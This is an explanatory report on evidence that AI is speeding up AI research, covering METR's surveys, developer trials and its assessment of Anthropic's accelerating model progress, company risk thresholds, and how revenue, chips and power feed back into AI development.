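METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them outside the big AI companies, about how AI changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest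 gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains before. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

METR has also criticised how Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that catastrophic risk from Claude automating research was very low. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion about risk, but only because of other evidence.

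### METR's trials with developers

A randomised trial can compare work done with and without AI, so it doesn't rely on people imagining how they would work without it. In METR's first such trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

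The trial doesn't refute Anthropic's fourfold figure, because it tested older models on developers who often had little experience with them. If the developers thought a task took 80% of the usual time when it took 119%, they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce the fourfold figure to 2.7, although the error may not be the same in both cases. The trial does show that experienced developers can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all.

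The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Developers would then be about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, but both intervals include zero change.

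METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five take nine hours and five take two, so AI saves 45% of the time. If the developer submits only the five tasks that take nine hours with AI, the measured saving is 10%.

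METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective. Other developers ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while waiting, so they struggled to say how long each task took. METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the gain and is redesigning the study. Both trials predate Claude Mythos Preview and involved open-source developers, so there is no controlled measurement of how much current models help researchers at an AI company.

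### From researcher uplift to the pace of research

Even an exact figure for uplift would not give the pace of research, which also depends on compute. Greenblatt's rough formula multiplies uplift^0.55 by the growth in experiment compute^0.45. He also attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which AI labour does not speed up. With compute held to its usual growth, the estimates above lead to very different results:

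| Source of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Speed of research | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush's factors in Kwa's simplest model | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The formula is also uncertain. Greenblatt considers exponents on uplift from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, so a fourfold uplift would make AI progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic judged in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is a smaller speedup than the formula gives for the fourfold uplift its staff had reported in March.

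The companies' figures are good evidence that agents took over most of the coding within about a year and a half and now do a growing share of the research under supervision. The figures don't show how much faster research has become, because they are consistent with both a small speedup and a large one. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they use. METR recommends asking managers how much more value their teams produce, since managers are more used to judging whether spending on AI is worthwhile.

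## Has AI already sped up AI progress?

Another way to look for a speedup is to measure how fast the models improve. METR did this inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Public figures for the whole industry don't show the rate doubling.

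### What METR had access to

According to thezvi, who quotes the assessment at length, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, staff numbers, spending on agents and the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods. It also saw internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done by itself, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data and running analyses for the project, so METR depended on the company for some of the analysis as well as the data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

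The main public result is that Anthropic's models' scores on the AECI, the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is that the current pace is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement about it within METR's team.

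METR had not expected to find much acceleration. The German text reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* gives two reasons: ideas get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on growing compute. To double its pace, a company would therefore probably need some other input to grow remarkably fast. AI labour is the obvious candidate, but it first needs to be clear that the pace has really changed.

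### How to measure a change of slope

Suppose that each model has a score *S* and a date *t*. To look for a change of pace at date *T*, one can fit the line

*S* = *a* + *b*·*t* + *d*·max(0, *t* − *T*)

Before *T* the last term is zero and the score rises by *b* points a year. After *T* it rises by *b* + *d* points a year, so the acceleration is (*b* + *d*)/*b*. The later slope on METR's chart is 29 points a year, according to a comment by dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*. Dividing by the acceleration of 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15. In the year from October 2025, Anthropic's models gained as many points as they would have in almost two years at the earlier rate.

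The result depends as much on the old slope as on the new one. If the new slope is 29, growth has accelerated by a factor of 2.2 with an old slope of 13, but only 1.6 with an old slope of 18. According to Infobae, METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

Anthropic's scores may have both jumped and started rising faster, but a line of this kind can only show the change in slope. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses how far Claude Mythos Preview scored above earlier models in spring 2026. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well.

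In round numbers, suppose the score rose 29 points in a year and Mythos arrived halfway through. The first six months at the old slope add 7.5 points, and the last six at the steeper slope add about 12. The jump accounts for the remaining 9 or so. A jump can come from a single decision, such as training a larger model, and need not happen again. Without another jump, the expected rise from here on is about 24 points a year, not 29. However, dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump with no change of slope.

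The choice of models matters too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the range of METR's own results, while thezvi and Infobae report the estimates from two of Anthropic's system cards, the documents that it publishes with new models:

| Estimate for Anthropic | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
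| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, lowest and highest across methods | 1.1 and 2.9 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

All these figures are above 1, but an acceleration of 1.1 would hardly matter. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't reach that low because it reflects only how far the scores scatter around one chosen line and leaves out how much the estimate changes with the choice of line.

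Some of the points may also be near-duplicates. Two of the unreleased versions share dates with public models, and dprkay infers that each pair came from the same pretrained model. The scores within a pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress. If the calculation counts such a pair as two separate models, the interval is too narrow.

### Compute and the other possible causes

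METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute did grow, but steady growth produces a steady slope, so compute would have to grow faster than before to explain a steeper one.

Epoch's index gains about 4.5 points per doubling of training compute in the regression that Cunningham and colleagues used. If Anthropic's index gains the same amount, 14 extra points a year would take about three extra doublings. A company that used to triple its training compute each year would have had to multiply it by about 26 each year instead. METR had Anthropic's records of training compute, and a change that large would be hard to miss in them.

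Before METR's assessment, Forecasting AI Futures suggested that Mythos Preview might have scored high because it used unusually large compute, since leaked information placed it in a new class of models above Opus. If so, the pace of progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR's finding makes this a poor explanation for the whole year's pace, although a larger model could still have caused part of a one-time jump.

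In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist responds to METR's assessment with a rival explanation, based on looking at each company separately, that Anthropic's speedup may be the same one OpenAI had earlier. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's public index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. These models learn, through large amounts of reinforcement learning, to work through a problem before they answer. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024, but they began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025.

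This fits part of METR's account, since METR thinks causes other than AI labour probably played a large role in late 2025. But METR claims that AI has since become the main reason the faster pace continues. If Anthropic instead only caught up on a training method, its scores should follow a straight line after the break. If AI labour drives the growth and each model helps more than the last, the line should curve upward, and OpenAI, whose researchers also rely heavily on agents, should speed up a second time.

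So far nostalgebraist sees only one break at each company. That counts somewhat against METR's attribution, but a year of sparse scores is too little data to tell a straight line from a slightly curved one. A straight line wouldn't rule out AI labour either, because growing help from AI might only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. METR also mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which would be hard to explain by catching up alone.

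Better data, more staff and more compute for experiments could have contributed as well. METR's statement about compute covers only training.

### What it would mean for AI to cause 80% of the acceleration

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning the extra progress rather than all progress. If the pace rose from 15 to 29 points a year, AI would supply about 11 of the 14 extra points, which is a little under 40% of the full 29.

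The same figures imply that Anthropic would gain about 18 points a year today without AI's help. On these figures, its models are improving 1.9 times as fast as they used to, but only about 1.6 times as fast as they would without that help. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, AI's contribution falls to about 5 points a year.

For AI to double the pace of progress, it has to help researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text. Her argument runs as follows:

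1. Capability depends on training compute and on algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two are about equally important, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the speed therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
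3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps growing. After several months of rapid progress, Cotra arrives at an uplift of perhaps 10, though she considers substantially higher or lower values plausible.

She points out that this is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October, but those informal polls are weak support.

Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour slightly more weight and leaves out the third step, gives lower figures. Under it, a full doubling requires an uplift of about 5, and the requirement falls to just under 4 if AI causes 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration. Both are well above the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output in the spring. Newer models could have raised the uplift enough, but for METR's attribution to be right, they must help researchers much more than the models of a few months earlier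 did.

A survey at OpenAI points to a smaller effect there. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If that is the most they would give up, the agents must make each remaining person about 1.67 times as productive, which by Greenblatt's formula speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. Asked separately about compute, they said they would give up 30% of their team's share. These trades are hypothetical and come from a different company, so they don't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, but they don't suggest a doubling either.

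At Anthropic too, people still run the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the finding by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### What the redactions do to the evidence

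METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the report's findings depended on it. The findings did depend on material that Anthropic removed. According to Cotra, this included the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI and a wide range of other evidence for the acceleration itself.

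The analysis of bottlenecks is also missing, so outsiders can't tell which ones came close to holding back progress. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it says it isn't confident in this result, and that its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information.

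In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish said Anthropic redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is plausible, since competitors would want to know what made Anthropic's research faster. McCandlish also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

Outsiders can examine the change of slope, because METR published a chart of the scores and a similar break appears in Epoch's public index, but they have to trust METR about the cause. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly. That may be true, but readers can't know whether they would have drawn the same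 conclusion from the same material. The 80% is best treated as an informed judgement by people with unusual access, not as a measurement.

Later assessments may be more open. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems that is broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval. Limited redactions still apply to matters such as customer data and some details of model design.

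### Why the public record shows no doubling

Epoch AI's index tracks the best score that any company's model has reached. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that this score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its September 2026 update puts the rate at 14 points a year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. The industry's best score therefore kept rising at about the same pace in the year that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled.

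These findings are compatible because a company that is behind can speed up without changing how fast the industry's best score rises. Suppose that company A's best model scores 150 and gains 15 points a year, while company B's scores 138 and gains 8. If B doubles its pace to 16, it reaches 154 after a year, when A is at 165. The best score has risen by 15 points, as it would have without B's speedup. B's speedup affects the best score only once B overtakes A, and even then that score rises just one point a year faster. On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI led the index after its speedup in 2024 and Anthropic has only recently caught up. The same effect probably also explains why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

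The two indexes also measure slightly different things. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's contains more mathematics. If models are improving fastest at coding, that would make Anthropic's index rise faster. Forecasting AI Futures raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

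Unreleased models add to the gap. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. A public index can't include these models until their developer releases them. A constant delay between training and release would hide the latest months of progress but leave the slope unchanged. A growing delay would also flatten the public slope. If internal scores rise by 29 points in a year while the delay grows from one month to four, the public sees only nine months of that progress, or about 22 points. Against an old slope of 15 points a year, progress would appear to be 1.5 times as fast, when internally it is 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model has the same effect.

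Unreleased models can't explain the whole difference, though, because Anthropic's own estimate was already 1.7 before METR added the newest ones. The unreleased models are more useful for determining the shape of the curve. The later internal models scored too high for Mythos to have been a single step up, with the same pace before and after. The public models alone leave room for that interpretation, as thezvi acknowledges.

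### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam doubts that any of these benchmark scores are much of a guide to real work. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's data on its own research tasks as flat. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* extends the argument with newer data from OpenAI and Google. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy problems over the messy ones of everyday work. He finds that the length of OpenAI's real tasks that agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's time horizons predicts.

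The newer OpenAI data make "flat" too strong, since agents' success on two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. But a slow-growing 80% horizon is compatible with that increase. Fitting the kind of curve that METR uses to OpenAI's success rates for two- to four-hour and four- to eight-hour tasks gives the following rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
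| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

All four values lie below or near the short end of the data, and those for 80% success are far outside it, so they only illustrate the point. Agents can get much better at hard tasks without becoming much more reliable on easy ones. Naam is therefore right that agents are far from ready to work unsupervised for days. But an agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher time if its mistakes are quick to spot, and Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant. The 50% horizon, which more than doubled, is more relevant to that use.

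Naam's argument doesn't test METR's finding directly because he uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published as much detail as OpenAI. But it does apply to the index behind the finding, and METR agrees that the focus on tasks with checkable answers could make the acceleration look larger than it is. METR also says that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact, so the error could go either way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, concludes that the skills relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

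### The companies' official thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to safeguards for dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the July 2026 version sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

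Both conditions leave a lot to judgement. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace for part of that period, the policy's comparison would give less than 1.9. But the word "expect" makes the threshold easier to meet, because the company can declare it met before any measurement shows a doubling.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument about automated research overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In August Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it did so with less conviction because models scored too close to the maximum on its best task-based tests for the tests to show further gains. Anthropic said at the time that its research was not yet going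 twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR disagreed in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but considers it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. According to KSL, METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

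The dispute may come partly from the choice of comparison. Anthropic's August statement compared its research with the same research without AI, whereas the policy compares its models' progress with past progress. On METR's central figures for October, model progress was 1.6 times what it would have been without AI and 1.9 times past progress. A company could therefore truthfully deny a doubling on the first comparison while being close to one on the second.

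Anthropic wrote in its stock market prospectus, filed in early November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted by Cotra. She concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on models it expected to have. That satisfies the policy as written, but it is a forecast and doesn't confirm METR's measurement.

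A week later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the level below "Critical", which it reserves for fully automated research. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, a model is High if it gives every OpenAI researcher as much help, relative to 2024, as a very good mid-career engineer would. Unlike Anthropic's definition, this one concerns help to researchers rather than the acceleration of progress, so the rating doesn't imply that OpenAI's models are improving any faster than before.

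## How do revenue, chips and power feed back into better AI?

An AI developer can improve its models by finding better methods or by using more chips. In the software loop, AI speeds up the search for better methods using the chips a company already has. In the hardware and revenue loop, better models earn more money, those earnings and investment from people who expect more of them pay for data centres, and the extra computing power trains and runs still better models. Anthropic is counting on both loops. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's stock market prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement and a warning that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals.

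### How sales turn into research

Sales depend a lot on how a company's newest model compares with its rivals'. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026 and then stalled, largely because customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2. But the stall began around the end of September, and OpenAI didn't publish GPT-6.2's system card until 17 November, so customers' reaction to that model can't be the whole explanation.

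Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the third quarter. In thezvi's view, people disliked several of its models at the time, and OpenAI's Astra was strong. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and the company's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

Much of the money goes back into research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* works out from the prospectus how the company divided its compute budget:

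| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In one year, revenue rose 14-fold and spending on compute for research and internal use rose about fivefold. Research and internal use now account for at least two-thirds of the compute budget.

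Money takes much longer than software to affect research:

| Step | Approximate time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start using a better method or model | Days to weeks | Anthropic's staff use new models before their release |
| A developer rents chips that another company already has or will soon have | Months | Anthropic's deals with SpaceXAI began in May 2026, with full capacity due in December |
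| A developer orders new capacity | 12 to 18 months | Anthropic's usual lead time |
| A partner builds a large data centre | Two years or more | Meta will lease a site in Texas from 2028 and one in Louisiana from 2029 |
| Companies build chip factories and power stations | Several years | |

The computing power that Anthropic used in late 2026 mostly reflects the demand it expected in 2025. Actual demand was higher, and its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If it overestimated demand, that figure would fall just as fast.

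### Filed figures and leaked ones

Anthropic's finances are better documented than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. US rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus but not the figures for part of a year. OpenAI is still private, and most of the figures on its finances come from reporters' unnamed sources.

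| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts in the prospectus |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Part-year accounts in the prospectus |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases | $895.4 billion, later $900.9 billion | Amended prospectus |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Leaked investor figures |
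| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's compute commitments to 2030 | About $750 billion | Press report |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 | $720–740 billion | The companies' own forecasts |

Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives Anthropic's revenue and the first figure for its commitments. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* gives the updated commitments figure. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on a single unnamed source. Reuters could not immediately verify the November figure, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. A higher figure of $70 billion was OpenAI's projection for the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic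 raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

The two companies also count revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for access to a model, and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while OpenAI, for some of these sales, reports only $80. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) warns about this difference, which makes Anthropic's lead in revenue look larger than it is. The difference doesn't explain the gap in third-quarter operating losses, which were $567 million at Anthropic and $10.9 billion at OpenAI.

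Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is mostly an accounting effect. The company had raised money through notes that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The increase accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

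Anthropic's commitments run to 2045, and only $70.7 billion falls due within 12 months of 30 September 2026. OpenAI's are more urgent. If OpenAI has to pay the $750 billion evenly from 2027 to 2030, it will owe almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue in November.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues left the revenue loop out of their calibration, but public figures allow a rough guess at its strength. Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI developers, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index was rising by about 15 points a year. If better models caused all of that growth, each point on the index raised revenue by about 8%.

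Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, which at that rate would raise revenue by 42%. If the companies then bought 42% more compute, models would gain another 2.3 points, then 1.1, and so on. Each gain would be about half the previous one, a loop strength of 0.5, so the total would be about 9 points, double the effect of the first purchase. With revenue growth of 4.7 times, Todd's figure for 2025, the strength would be 0.67.

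Adding either figure to the 0.56 that the calibration implies for the core software loop brings the total above 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. However, both figures are probably too high, because customers also spend more as they find new uses for the models they already have. If better models caused only half the growth in 2024, the revenue loop's strength falls to 0.25 and the total to 0.8. Even a total above 1 would produce only a slow acceleration if each round had to wait more than a year for new chips.

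### Why the money must come from the whole economy

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own many of the data centres in which AI developers rent capacity. After their first-quarter results, the four planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. If they kept up that growth, their spending would develop as follows:

| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion |
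| 2027 | $1.3 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion |
| 2031 | $12.6 trillion |

After about 4.6 years, the total passes $10 trillion a year, roughly a twelfth of current annual world output.

Customers would eventually have to pay for all this. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and network equipment, which last about six years. If the same is true of the other three companies, the equipment bought from 2026 to 2031 would lose about $3 trillion of its value in 2031 alone. Anthropic and OpenAI together now have revenue at a rate of about $130 billion a year. Selling tools to programmers could not fill that gap, so AI would have to earn money in most of the economy, by doing work that firms now pay people to do or by creating new products.

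The four companies are already close to the limit of what they can fund from their own operations. In the first nine months of 2026, they invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion from operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, operations had brought in $144 billion more than the companies invested. Google and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares.

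LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that these four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the same nine months. It also cites Bank of America's estimate that capital spending by large cloud companies will reach $1.16 trillion in 2027. If that estimate covers the same four companies, their spending growth would slow to about 60%, and they would still spend $163 billion more than they take in. Further growth in spending therefore depends on how much lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn.

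### What GATE adds

The 77% example assumes a growth rate, but investors will pay for the next data centre only if they expect it to earn enough. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the economy during the transition to advanced AI, makes investment depend on what that investment yields. It combines a model of how computing power produces AI capability, a model of how capability lets AI take over tasks, and a growth model in which research gradually gets harder. As AI takes over more tasks, the economy produces more and can invest more.

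A simplified example shows how diminishing returns can end exponential growth in AI investment. Suppose the first trillion dollars invested adds $500 billion a year to economic output, the second adds $200 billion and the third $50 billion. If the equipment lasts six years, the first trillion brings in $3 trillion and the second $1.2 trillion, but the third only $300 billion. Investors who foresaw this would stop at $2 trillion, however fast spending had grown before. If AI then learned to do more kinds of work, the third trillion might become worthwhile.

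*GATE* also includes adjustment costs, which make faster construction more expensive. A company that wants to build three years' worth of data centres in one year has to outbid others for electricians and transformers, so waiting may be cheaper. Users can change the assumptions in an online version and compare the results, which makes *GATE* more useful for exploring scenarios than for predicting a date.

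### AI in chip design and cooling

AI can also improve the hardware directly, and Google has the best-documented case. Chip designers arrange large blocks of circuitry so that the connections are short and the chip uses little power. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a system trained by reinforcement learning could produce such a layout in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google has used the system, later named AlphaChip, for several generations of its TPU AI chips. Other chip-design researchers disputed the comparison with existing methods, partly because Google had not released everything they needed to repeat it.

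Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve later found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to use the simplified circuit in a new TPU.

Neither system makes the whole hardware cycle much faster. It takes years to design a chip, test it and set up production. If a project takes 30 months and AI reduces three months of layout work to a day, the project still takes about 27 months. To shorten it much further, AI would also have to speed up checking and manufacturing, and some manufacturing steps take a fixed time because they are physical processes.

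The gains from better data-centre cooling are similarly limited. In 2016 DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling in Google's data centres by up to 40%, which reduced the total overhead by 15%. If a data centre uses 100 megawatts for its chips and 12 for everything else, reducing the 12 by 15% frees 1.8 megawatts, enough for less than 2% more chips. This is worth having at Google's size, but even eliminating the overhead would allow only 12% more chips.

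AI models can also become cheaper to run, which has a larger effect. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a combination of lower price and better efficiency. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. These software gains make more chips available for research, as a delivery of new chips would.

### Shortages of chips, memory and power

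Money buys more computing only if suppliers can deliver it. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had. Such shortages have pushed up prices. Todd notes that the price of computing usually falls by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. A company that doubles its budget while the price rises by 30% gets only 54% more computing.

A shortage of memory could limit the supply of AI chips even if there are enough processors. Each AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. These companies can switch some production lines from ordinary memory to the faster kind, but a new factory takes years. If they can supply memory for only a million AI chips, an order for two million processors will yield only a million finished chips.

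Getting electricity may take even longer. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay connections to the grid, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, but that doesn't speed up the permits. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

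Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft has already lowered its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Delays in getting electricity also cost money. If computing gets 30% cheaper in a year, $10 billion of chips that sit unused for that year without power lose about $3 billion of their value.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

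Many of the companies that sell computing to Anthropic also invest in it. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7%. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of shares when Anthropic went public, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic may spend part of this money on their chips and data centres, so a supplier's sales can rise even if AI users spend no more than before.

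Anthropic's customers provide better evidence of demand. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with the company. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so investors' money had covered only a small part of its costs.

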